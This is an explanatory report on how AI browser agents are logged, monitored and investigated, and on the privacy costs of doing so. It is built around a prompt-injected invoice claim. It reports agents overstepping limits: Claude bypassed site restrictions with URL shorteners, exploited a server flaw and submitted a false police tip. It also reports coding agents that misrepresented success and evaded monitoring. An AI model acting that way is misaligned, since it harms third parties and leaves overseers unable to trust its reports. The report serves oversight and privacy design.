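*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines whether developers help outsiders recognise and monitor their agents. It catalogues 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Five are browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas.

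| Finding | Count | Agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| No public information on a safety-related item | 24 of 40 items | Browser agents |
| Users can't easily intervene during a task | 2 of 5 | Browser agents |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 of 30 | All |
| Summary of reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 of 30 | All |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 of 30 | All |
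| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 of 30 | All |
| Stable identifiers and network addresses published for websites to check | 7 of 30 | All |
| Requests that resemble a person's use of Chrome | 6 of 30 | All |

Only the first two rows are specific to browser agents. The monitoring and disclosure counts also include chat assistants and business automation tools, so they don't give a rate for browser agents. The 40 items are eight safety topics, such as protections and outside testing, for each of the five products. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed and did not test the products, so an agent with no documented monitoring might still be monitored. The index also predates the launch of Chrome's auto browse.

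Even so, the figures suggest that a website operator can't expect agents to identify themselves. The supplier could look for the identifiers that some vendors publish, but not finding one wouldn't show that the visitor was human. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

One product in the index, ChatGPT Agent, used a virtual browser hosted by OpenAI and attached a digital signature to each request. A website could check the signature against OpenAI's published key to confirm where the request came from. The supplier's log could then reliably separate the agent's visits from the customer's, but the signature wouldn't prove that the customer had approved a particular order. Signing would also make the agent easy to block, so a vendor whose customers want access to every site has a reason not to do it.

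A company can solve part of the problem itself by giving the agent its own account in the expense system. The system's log would then distinguish the agent from the employee without the vendor's help, and the company could block the agent's account from approving claims. Harmonic Security reports that Anthropic's Slack agent works this way in channels, using its own accounts rather than those of the person who called on it. But someone has to set up an account for every service, and many people choose an agent that runs in their own browser to avoid that work.

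### What a click leads to and why the agent made it

A log can list every click correctly and still leave the outcome uncertain. If an agent filing an expense claim clicks "Submit", loses its connection and clicks again, the log will show two clicks, but the expense system may have received one claim, two or none. The company has to check the expense system's own records to find out which.

The page addresses in a log can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services, which create short web addresses that redirect to longer ones, to get around limits in the tool it used for fetching pages. A log that kept only the address Claude requested would show the shortening service and not the page it redirected to, so a useful log also records the final address after any redirects.

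The agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. Berschadski writes that Chrome's agent logs its "exact logic" in the work log. But in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the interfaces of 22 agents and concluded that visible reasoning helps users oversee an agent only if it matches the process that produced the action. Too little detail in a log can also hide problems, while too much overwhelms the reader.

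There is some evidence that agents' accounts of their own work can be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The record of its actions included the deletion, so a reader could catch the error by checking the summary against that record. Zhang also found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions. The rates for browser agents may differ, but even a much lower rate would matter to a purchasing department that handles a thousand invoices a month.

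After a prompt injection, the agent could give a misleading explanation without any sign of concealment. If hidden text in the invoice gave the total as £4,180, the work log might read "Entered the total from the invoice". That would be true, but it would leave out why the figure was wrong. Anthropic's compliance transcripts exclude the model's reasoning, but the missing PDF is a greater loss for this investigation, because with it an investigator could find the hidden text whatever explanation the agent gave.

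### Incomplete and altered records

An investigator also needs to know whether the log is complete and whether anyone has changed it. Records on the employee's computer offer the least assurance of this, because a user can normally clear the browsing history and a program that took over the computer might alter it. A copy on the vendor's servers is harder for the employee or a hijacked extension to change.

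Even a server-side transcript may contain material from the employee's computer, because the software there can send earlier parts of a conversation back to the model as context. A tampered extension could in principle insert a false reply this way. If a reply attributed to Claude doesn't match any that Anthropic captured, the transcript labels it "client_asserted" and includes a warning that its authorship is unverified. If an investigator copied the reply into a report without the label, readers wouldn't see that warning.

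If the software on the employee's computer cancels a request before Claude has finished replying, the transcript omits the whole reply, including any part the employee had already seen. An employee who stopped the agent because of an alarming message might therefore be unable to show anyone that message. Anthropic also withholds some content under its own data-handling policies and gives it the same label as content it never captured, so the administrator can't tell the two apart.

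The company's own export program can also lose records. New activity usually takes a few minutes to appear in the Compliance API, so a program that requests only sessions updated since its previous run can permanently miss a session whose last activity Anthropic was still processing during that run. Anthropic recommends that each search cover activity from a few minutes before the previous run began, with duplicates then removed.

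OpenAI's immutable files protect against later editing, which matters if the suspect in an investigation is an administrator, but they don't include events that OpenAI never logged. A company can test for missing events by running a task with a known number of uploads and form submissions, then counting them in the export.

### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. It told them that it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted the tip.

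The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. An alarm triggered only by forbidden actions could therefore have missed the tip. An alert for every form submitted to a site outside Anthropic would have caught it, but would also have flagged many harmless submissions.

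The police also had a record, because the tip had arrived through their website. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, and the department did not know an AI had written it until Anthropic contacted it. Both organisations held evidence of the event for more than two months. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic's October report groups such incidents into four categories. Two are the sensitive forms and the URL shorteners. In the other two, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. They come from its own tests and internal use, so they don't show how often customers' browser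 agents behave this way. Anthropic has direct access to its models' records and a strong interest in finding such behaviour, so an ordinary employer is unlikely to search its logs more thoroughly.

The volume of records is part of the difficulty. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an earlier AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search missed a group of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and discovered an incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The wider search found the known incidents again and no others as severe.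 Automated review can evidently cover a huge archive, but it finds incidents reliably only if somebody includes the right records and knows what to look for.

After the October report, Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A purchasing department can't do the same, because its agent needs the supplier's portal.

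The department can set alerts in advance for a changed reimbursement account, a fourth claim in a three-invoice task or an upload to an unfamiliar site. These would produce far less to read than a full transcript of every session, but none of them would catch the £4,180 claim, which involved a permitted form on a permitted site. To catch it, the company would have to compare each claim with a total it obtained independently, such as the supplier's monthly statement. That check doesn't require an agent log, and it works whether the agent or the employee typed the figure.

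## What monitoring and usage data reveal about people

An agent record detailed enough to explain the £4,180 claim will probably also contain unrelated information. It could include the employee's salary, a colleague's pharmacy receipt or a supplier contact's mobile number, if the agent had a page open that showed them. Most of this data leaves the browser whether or not anyone investigates a claim, because a model on a remote server has to receive an invoice before it can copy it.

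### Five purposes for the same data

A vendor or an employer may want the data from a browser session for any of five purposes:

| Purpose | What it requires from the invoice errand | How long it requires the data |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The pages the agent is working on | Until the task ends |
| Detecting harm | Page text to scan for injected instructions, and the agent's actions | Seconds for an automatic check, months for an investigation |
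| Fixing faults | The error and the steps that led to it | Until an engineer has fixed the fault |
| Measuring product use | Counts, such as how many people uploaded a file | Until someone has added up the totals |
| Training models | Whole examples of tasks, good and bad | Until training ends, though the model may memorise parts |

The errand can't happen without running the model. It could happen without the other four, although going without harm detection would be risky.

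The same page text can serve several purposes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one classifier checks incoming content for injected instructions and another checks every action before it runs, so the page text given to the model is also used to detect harm. One of the extension's permissions lets it identify itself to Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic says helps the company understand how people use the extension and troubleshoot problems. A user who installs the extension can't allow the troubleshooting while refusing the usage measurement.

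Nobody can reliably tell how a vendor will use browser data by watching the network. Even a researcher who decrypts the traffic from their own browser can see only what the browser sent and to which server. The vendor decides afterwards whether to delete the page, show it to an engineer or add it to a training set, and the outgoing request looks the same in each case. A separate address for telemetry is a clue, but fault reports and usage counts may well go to the same address.

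An employee who asks an agent to enter an invoice has agreed to let the model read it, but not to let engineers study it or the vendor train on it. Some companies treat these uses separately in their terms. OpenAI keeps its model-improvement setting in a different menu from its memory settings. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service passes chats to other companies' models, and those companies make two separate promises, with some documented exceptions: to delete prompts and replies immediately after generating a reply (zero data retention), and never to train on the conversations. A vendor could keep the promise about training but not the one about deletion, for example by storing chats for a year to investigate abuse.

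Many people may not know what they have agreed to. *PrivWeb* (2025) includes a preliminary study of 15 people, who often misunderstood what web agents do with data. The sample is too small to show how common the misunderstanding is, but most users probably could not list the five purposes.

### What leaves the browser in one session

Suppose the employee uses Claude in Chrome for the invoice errand. Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when a user opens the side panel, so data may leave the browser before the employee types anything. If that tab is open to payroll, the screenshot shows the employee's salary.

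Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in. Everything visible there becomes part of the conversation, and Anthropic says that Claude can't filter out sensitive content. Some of that content concerns people who don't use the agent and may not know it exists. An invoice might give the name and direct line of a clerk at the supplier, and the front page of the expense system might list colleagues' recent claims, including one for hospital parking. The page text that Claude reads can reveal more, since it may include parts that the employee would have had to scroll to see.

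Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information. An expense system arguably fits both descriptions. Yet Anthropic also suggests using the extension's image uploads for expense reports, so an employee who follows one guide could go against the other without realising.

Web addresses also leave the user's computer. An address can contain a search term or the name of a document, and a list of addresses with times shows roughly how someone spent their morning. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the extension checks for high-risk sites on the user's computer or has to send addresses to a server. The browser's stored history is a separate source of data. Smart Window, an optional AI mode in Firefox, uses knowledge of past browsing. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* says that the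 assistant learns how a person uses the web, and that Mozilla collects information about browsing activity to make this work.

Usage events typically record that somebody used a feature and when. Anthropic tells administrators to allow connections to "standard telemetry services" but doesn't list the data these services receive. Even events with no page content can reveal when an employee starts work, takes breaks and stops.

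Anthropic saves each session from the cloud version of the side panel to the user's history. The company does not support zero data retention for Claude in Chrome, so even large customers can't have sessions discarded as soon as Claude replies. Users can keep passwords out of the saved sessions with the 1Password integration, which fills in logins without giving Claude the password.

Keeping only the list of actions would reveal less than keeping the prompts, page text, screenshots and model outputs, but it could still reveal a good deal. *AgentTell* (2026) investigates whether an agent that learns something private on one website reveals it through its actions on another, with no attacker involved. It focuses on cases where the user has forbidden the disclosure and the agent could finish the task without it. For example, an agent that has read about an employee's injury in their email might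 tick "step-free access" when it books a hotel for a work trip. The hotel site's operator could then guess that the employee was injured, and so could an administrator who read only the action log.

### Recording the person instead of the agent

The invoice errand takes about ten minutes, but Computer History, an optional feature of OpenAI's Mac app, can record what the person does during the rest of the day in the apps and websites they choose to include. ChatGPT can then use that record to find, for example, the document they were working on yesterday.

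ChatGPT's screen context capture is off by default. OpenAI says that in business accounts, an administrator has to grant access before an employee can opt in. The Enterprise version dates from 13 August 2026, and users can view or delete what it has stored, according to Collab365 Spaces' *OpenAI gives Enterprise admins control over ChatGPT screen context capture*. The feature excludes private browsing and does not take screenshots or record sound. At launch, OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

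Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that ChatGPT uses the Mac's accessibility features, instead of screenshots, to read the text on the screen and to track clicks, typing and switches between apps. This protects privacy less than it might seem to, because the text of a private message is about as revealing as a picture of it and much easier to search.

OpenAI asks users to pause collection during communications unless the people involved have agreed. This relies on an employee remembering to pause before each chat, and the colleague they are talking to has no obvious way to check whether they did.

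### Two audits from 2025

The descriptions above come mostly from vendors. In 2025, two groups of researchers measured what AI tools in the browser do with personal data, but the products have changed since then.

Ukani and colleagues applied 15 measurements to eight browser agents, mainly in autumn 2025, and found 30 privacy concerns. They counted a concern only if a person using the agent's underlying browser directly would not have faced it. For agents built on Chromium, they made the comparison with ordinary Chrome. The total therefore estimates the risk that the agent adds, but many of the 30 concerns have little to do with collecting data:

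| What they measured | Concerns | Connection with data collection |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's components | 8 | Seven agents could use only models that run off the user's device |
| Protection from insecure or malicious sites | 8 | None directly |
| Protection from tracking across sites | 3 | Two agents made tracking easier; one kept browsing data without telling users or letting them delete it |
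| Answers to cookie banners and permission requests | 5 | Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test |
| Personal information given to websites | 6 | Agents passed on details that users had shared elsewhere |

Ukani and colleagues found that seven of the eight browser agents they studied use off-device models, so page content has to go to somebody else's server. The eighth, Browser Use, lets people run the model on their own computer. The finding is based on documentation and source code, and the researchers leave tracing what happens to the data afterwards to future work. It is evidence that vendors receive the data, but it doesn't establish whether they misuse it.

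The tests of personal information examined what agents disclosed to a different recipient, the website. The researchers invented a user called Sarah, gave each agent details about her through channels such as an earlier chat, and asked it to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. Some pages offered a discount in return for personal details, and others hid the price until the agent supplied them. The agents Claude Computer Use and Director gave away Sarah's email address, login, age, gender, sexual orientation and race. Director also gave away her credit card number. Claude for Chrome, as Anthropic's extension was then called, shared only her age and zip code, and only when the page hid the price. Director's makers dismissed the report, while Anthropic asked for more information, which the researchers provided.

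*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), the earlier audit, examined the network traffic of the ten most popular AI assistant extensions. These mostly answered questions and summarised pages. Ukani and colleagues don't count them as browser agents because they couldn't automate the browser, but the extensions had similar access to what their users were reading.

Nine of the ten assistants generated their answers on a server, and some did so automatically when the user ran a search. The extensions sent anything from part of a page to its full underlying code. One extension, Merlin, also took what users typed into forms. In the researchers' tests, it collected medical records from a university health portal, student records from a teaching site and a social security number entered on a US tax agency page.

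Merlin, Sider and TinaMind sent identifiers to Google's analytics services, and Merlin also sent the user's actual questions. Analytics services exist to measure use, so the three probably sent the data at least partly for that purpose. Vekaria and colleagues raise the possibility that the questions were used for advertising, but the destination alone doesn't show whether they were.

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built profiles of users. They revealed hints about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then asked questions to test whether the assistant used them. Four assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, showed signs of profiling on all five attributes, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of it. People don't have to state such details directly for a model to infer them. In earlier research cited by Vekaria and colleagues, a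 language model inferred private attributes from people's posts on sites such as Reddit, and its first guess was right 85% of the time. Months of prompts and page text would probably give a model more information than those posts did.

### An extension that collected AI conversations

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension marketed as protecting users' privacy, was copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services. When a user opened one of these services, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the browser functions that handle network requests, so every prompt and reply passed through it. The extension then sent copies to its maker's servers, whether or not the VPN was switched on.

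Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores, including an ad blocker. Together the eight listings had over 8 million users, though presumably not all of them talked to chatbots. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it benefits from alarm about them, but Urban VPN's own privacy policy supports Koi's central claim. In the policy, which Koi quotes, Urban VPN acknowledged collecting prompts and AI outputs and disclosing prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It also named BiScience, an affiliated company that Koi describes as a data broker, as a recipient of browsing data. Urban VPN had not responded to CyberInsider's questions when the site published its report.

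The company's setup screen mentioned processing AI chats to provide "protections", such as a warning when a user was about to share an email address with a chatbot. According to Koi, turning the warnings off did not stop the collection. Users had thus agreed to harm detection, but the company also collected their chats for marketing. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) described this as data collection that is technically disclosed but far outside what users expect.

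People who already had the extension got even less notice. The collection began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, and browsers install extension updates automatically, usually without asking for consent again.

Urban VPN's method required much the same access as a legitimate product that screens employees' prompts, although Urban VPN was neither an employer's monitoring tool nor a browser agent. An employee looking at the two in Chrome's menus might see little difference. This kind of extension could also expose agent sessions. If the purchasing employee reopened the invoice session on Claude's website, a script that copied conversations there could probably read it, including any invoice text that Claude quoted.

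### The cost of false alarms

Legitimate monitoring also reduces privacy, because someone has to look at the sessions the detector flags. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a month, and one is harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, or about 100 a month.

| | Sessions | Share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
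| Innocent | 9,999 | 1% | 99.99 |

The detector flags about 100 innocent sessions for each harmful one, so just under 1% of flagged sessions are harmful.

If the company has 500 employees who use agents equally often, reviewers will read about 1,200 innocent sessions a year, or between two and three per employee. At ten minutes each, this takes about 200 hours. The company can expect to catch 11 of the year's 12 harmful sessions.

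A detector that caught every harmful session would barely change these figures. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would cut the number of innocent sessions flagged from 100 to 10 a month. The result also depends on how common harm is. If ten sessions in 10,000 were harmful instead of one, nearly 9% of flagged sessions would be harmful.

The more actions a monitor checks in a session, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. At that rate, about 11% of innocent sessions with 30 actions would contain at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in unusual sessions, so the real share would be lower, and a blocked action often only makes the agent try something else. But a company that sent every alarm to a person could have over 1,000 innocent sessions to read each month.

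It makes sense for a detector of data theft to flag sessions more readily when they involve payroll, banking or health pages. The innocent sessions that reviewers read would therefore tend to be more private than those in a random sample.

### Whether the monitoring is worth it

One argument for monitoring is that users can't supervise agents themselves. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents approved a dangerous command, and nobody watches an agent that works in the background. A hijacked agent can also hurt people who never chose to use one. If hidden text in an invoice led an agent with payroll access to send out the bank details of all 500 employees at a company, they would lose far more privacy than if a colleague read two or three of their sessions a year. The vendor already receives the data needed to detect the attack because it runs the model, so an automatic scan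 there doesn't send the data to anyone new. Records can also protect an employee accused of inflating a claim to £4,180, who may have no other way to show that the agent typed the figure.

The case against monitoring starts with the people in the other 9,999 sessions, who did nothing wrong, and the colleagues and suppliers in their screenshots, who weren't asked. The stored sessions contain salaries, health details and private messages that an attacker could steal and a curious manager could search. The people recorded have to trust that nobody will use the data for anything else, and the Urban VPN case shows how badly that trust can be misplaced when the stated purpose is protection. Employees who know about the monitoring may stop using the browser for things they are entitled to do, such as looking up the company's sick-leave rules. The monitoring may also miss the harm that prompted it,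 such as the £4,180 claim, which the company could have caught without recording anyone's browsing.

Both sides could appeal to W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note by the standards body's architecture group on browsers and other software that acts on the web for a person. It sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Scanning pages for hidden instructions fits the duty of protection. Sending a transcript to the employee's manager is hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty, since the note says such software should put its user first when interests conflict. An employer could reply that the agent also owes loyalty to the company, which pays for it and is responsible for its actions. W3C does not formally endorse such notes.

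The arguments differ most over whether to keep a page after a program has scanned it for injected instructions. If the program discards the page immediately, no reviewer can read it and no thief can steal it from the archive. But the finance team noticed the £4,180 claim a month late, and if the page had been discarded, they would have had nothing to investigate.

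## Ways to collect less and still investigate

A company has options between keeping every page an agent reads and keeping none. It can keep some data out of the session, record only part of the rest, and restrict who can open what it stores. Each method makes an investigator's work harder in some way.

### Keeping data away from the agent

In *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, the developer Copes recommends giving an agent its own browser profile with only the accounts it needs. A profile is a separate set of cookies, history and extensions within the same browser. The purchasing employee would install the agent's extension in a new profile and sign in there only to the supplier's portal and the expense system. If the agent opened payroll, it would find a sign-in page. The profile would also help an investigator, because its history would contain little except the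 agent's work.

The separation weakens if the employee signs in to email to fetch a code and forgets to sign out. It also doesn't hide colleagues' claims on the front page of the expense system, because the task requires that site. Chrome's planned withholding of unrelated origins wouldn't hide them either, for the same reason.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar separation inside the agent. One agent holds the user's personal details and has no direct contact with outside services. A disposable agent carries out each task, and a filter gives it only the details the task requires. The filter has to determine which details those are, so it can pass on too much or too little.

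A password manager can keep logins from the agent. 1Password describes how this works with Claude:

1. Claude tells 1Password which site it wants to sign in to.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user the matching logins, and the user approves one or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login and submits the form. 1Password does this only on a site saved with that login.
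4. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

Through the 1Password integration, Claude receives a login's title, username and saved websites. It doesn't receive the password or one-time code, so these shouldn't appear in a transcript. Each new session needs a new approval, and 1Password discards its temporary copy of the login within nine hours. 1Password also adds each approval to the account's usage history, so an investigator has a record from outside Anthropic. The integration works only on Macs, and Anthropic leaves it off by default for organisations.

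1Password acknowledges that its protection ends at the sign-in. After that, the agent can read whatever the account displays, including a salary.

### Recording events without content

Event-only logging keeps a short entry for each of the agent's steps and leaves out prompts, page text and screenshots. If the invoice errand takes forty steps, forty 500-byte entries would take up 20 KB, which is 1/400 of the 8 MB needed for forty 200 KB screenshots. A 500-byte entry can still hold most of the fields in the sample log entry, including the origin and the uploaded file's fingerprint.

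| Question | 8 MB of screenshots | 20 KB of events |
|---|---|---|
| Which site received the file? | Usually clear, but a picture of the page may omit its address | Yes, from the origin |
| Did the agent send the right invoice? | Probably, if a picture shows the file's name or contents | Yes, if the fingerprint matches the right invoice's |
| Did hidden text mislead the agent? | Only if the text is visible in a picture | No |

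The smaller record works well for the first two questions. The fingerprint's one weakness is that some portals generate a new PDF for every download, so the codes may differ even when the invoice is the same.

The third question can't be answered from the event record. If the record includes typed values, it shows that the agent entered £4,180, but not what the agent had read beforehand. The screenshots might not help either, because white text on a white background is invisible in a picture, yet the model may have received it as page text. The company needs the text that went to the model, which takes up much less space than pictures. At 10 KB a page, forty pages would take 400 KB.

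Zhu and Pu (2026) measured a similar gap in *TelemetrySuffBench*. In their simulated workflows, one step chose the wrong record, later steps ran normally, and a final check found the mistake. They gave five language models different versions of the log and asked whether something had failed and where the failure began. With the full log, the models identified the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With three versions that left out most of the content, the models still detected almost every failure but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time.

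The models could detect failures easily because the log included the result of the final check. The expense system accepted the £4,180 claim without an error, so an event-only log might not show that anything was wrong.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models logs that fitted two causes equally well. Even when prompted to check whether the evidence was sufficient, two of the five models named a single cause every time. A company that asks an AI model to investigate from a small record may therefore get a confident answer that the record doesn't support.

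OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording what AI software does, makes event-only logging the default, so developers have to opt in to record prompts, outputs or the details of tool calls. A browser agent's default log entry could include the click tool's name but not the page or button. A company would need to add the origin, the target and any file fingerprint.

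Removing names from event records doesn't make them anonymous. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026), a study of personal data in web screenshots, cites research in which the shop and date of four card purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million people. A list of sites and visit times could identify an employee in much the same way.

### Redacting on the device

Redaction software finds personal details in a page or screenshot and covers or replaces them. It keeps those details from the agent's vendor if it runs before the page goes to the model, but not if it runs only before the page enters a log. The software can miss details or hide something the agent needs.

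Four publications from 2026 measured how well this works. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) and *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that work from screenshots. Zhao (2026) trained a detector called WebRedact on shopping pages. OpenAI (2026) tested Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details in text.

| System | What it missed or exposed | Effect on the agent's tasks |
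|---|---|---|
| PrivacyGuard | AI readers recovered about 8% of private fields | Success changed by between −3.6 and +2.2 percentage points |
| CAPED | Leakage score of 0.268, against 0.766 without protection | Success fell from 66.4% to 55.2% |
| WebRedact | About 27% of items in one test | Not measured |
| Privacy Filter | 2% of personal data in a general test, 20.5% in legal and medical text | Not measured |

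PrivacyGuard replaces each private detail with a numbered placeholder and keeps the real value on the phone. To type an address, the model returns the placeholder and the phone fills in the address. Under an earlier placeholder system, the AI readers recovered 21% to 22% of the fields. Yuan and Li also counted everything the readers could recover over five-turn sessions in English and Chinese, and found that 12% to 22% of the private values leaked. A forty-step errand gives the software many more chances to miss a private detail. Processing took about 1.4 seconds per upload on a 2022 phone, which would add nearly a minute to the errand.

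CAPED hides whatever the task doesn't require, including photos and message previews. Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much an observer could infer from the successful runs. Replacing only text barely lowered the score, to 0.752. In a separate test of 116 tasks, the agent completed 64 with CAPED and 77 without it. CAPED can temporarily reveal a hidden region the agent needs and log the exception, but the prototype shows everything on screens it doesn't recognise.

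Other researchers have also found that hiding private content makes agents less successful. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), letting the agent see the private details its task required improved its success rate, but not to the level it reached with full information. *PrivWeb* pauses the agent and asks the user before the agent can use highly sensitive details. The 14 participants in a study felt that this reduced the privacy risk and reported no extra mental effort, but the study did not measure how much data leaked.

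WebRedact takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, so it should be fast enough for a browser. Zhao trained it only on English-language shopping pages, and the items it missed include product details as well as personal data.

Privacy Filter also runs on a laptop or in a browser, but its accuracy depends heavily on nearby words. It found 91.9% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 31.8% of those that appeared alone. Expense systems could be difficult because business pages often put the label in a column heading, some distance from the value. Retraining the model on a tenth of the available legal and medical examples cut its miss rate on such text from 20.5% to 4%.

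The model looks for eight categories, such as names, account numbers and passwords. Salaries and medical purchases aren't among them. It would probably leave the £4,180 in a log, which is useful to the finance team, but it would leave an employee's salary there too. OpenAI warns that redacting too much can remove context that reviewers and auditors need.

### What redaction costs an investigator

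Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss directly in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They simulated data-processing jobs and introduced faults, such as returning one customer's records when asked for another's. A diagnostic program then read a version of the log and proposed a repair. They ran the repaired job to check its output, and separately checked whether the log exposed the customer.

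| Version of the log | Correct results in 210 faulty runs | Customer directly exposed in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 210 | 240 |
| Identifiers removed by pattern matching | 140 | 163 |
| Sensitive fields removed | 140 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms | 210 | 0 |

The two ordinary forms of redaction did badly on both measures. Pattern matching replaced the two customers' identifiers with placeholders, so the program couldn't detect that the records belonged to the wrong customer. An encoded copy of the right customer's email address could still survive in a notification, where an attacker could decode it.

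The last two versions remove the customer's identity but keep the comparison. A comparison fact records only the result of the comparison, for example that none of the records belong to the requested customer. Pseudonyms replace each customer's identity with a code that stays the same throughout one run. Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written program on 42 faults. It got the right result in all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts and 28 with either form of redaction.

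If a hidden instruction made the agent replace the employee's reimbursement account, pseudonyms would show that account A had become account B, whereas a redacted log might show only "account number" before and after the change. For the disputed claim, a comparison fact could record that the amount entered differed from the invoice total, without storing either figure. But the software making the comparison would have to find the real total, and the hidden text might cause it to pick the wrong figure too.

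Even with identifiers removed, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the log they saw. When Xu and colleagues removed seven count fields from the version with comparison facts, this attack stopped working and the first program still repaired every fault. The data was synthetic, and Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the attacks looked for, so real logs would probably leak more.

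The loss also depends on the investigator's question. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which agent in a group wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders had almost no effect on the method's accuracy.

### Alerts and capture around risky actions

A company could run a detector on the employee's computer and collect only its alerts. The detector would read each page and, if it suspected a hidden instruction, send the employer the time, the origin and the type of problem, but not the page itself. WebRedact and Privacy Filter show that small detectors can run locally, but they look for personal data, which is probably easier to recognise than an attack.

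An alert without the page's content is hard to check, and about 99 in 100 alerts would be false at the rates in the earlier false-alarm calculation. The reviewer could ask the employee to reopen the page, but an attacker may have changed it by then. If the detector misses an attack, the company has no record of it. Malicious software on the computer could also turn the detector off.

Triggered capture saves content only around risky actions, such as uploads, payments and form submissions. For the invoice errand, the software might save a screenshot before and after each of the three submissions, for a total of 1.2 MB instead of 8 MB. These screenshots would show £4,180 in the form but not the invoice itself, because the agent read it several steps earlier.

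The software could hold the whole session on the employee's computer and upload it only if a trigger occurred. If submission were a trigger, the company would still collect every session in full, because this errand always ends with one. With a narrower trigger, such as a changed bank account, the company would collect much less but miss the false claim.

Copying would be a better trigger in this case. Whenever the agent entered an amount, the software could save the text of the source document. Three 10 KB invoices would add 30 KB to the event record and preserve the hidden instruction. The software would have to identify the source document correctly, which is fairly easy with three invoices but harder when an agent combines figures from many pages.

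### Statistics instead of sessions

A vendor that wants to know how people use its agent needs totals, not individual sessions. Totals can still reveal something about one person, for example if a count rises by one on the day a new employee starts. Differential privacy limits this, usually by adding random noise to the results, so a company might publish that 209 employees had uploaded a file when the real number was 212. In its basic form, including a particular conversation can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the analyst chooses. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 11%.

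*Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to conversations with AI models. The software groups similar conversations and publishes a summary of each group, based on keywords that many of the conversations share. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, without letting analysts view individual conversations or images. It reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, and that an attack designed to reveal whether a particular conversation was in the data revealed little.

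Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation rather than everything one person has written, so an employee who asked about sick leave every week would get weaker protection than one who asked once. The noise is also more likely to hide real differences in small groups. The method can't help investigate a particular claim, because it limits what anyone can learn about a particular session.

### Deleting content or sealing it

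Short retention means deleting content after a set period, which has to be longer than the company usually takes to notice a problem. The finance team noticed the £4,180 claim after a month, so deleting page text after 14 days would have destroyed the evidence about it. Keeping the text for 60 days and the event records for a year would suit this company better, unless the law requires a different period. The company also needs a way to pause deletion once somebody disputes a claim. Its deletions don't affect the vendor's copy.

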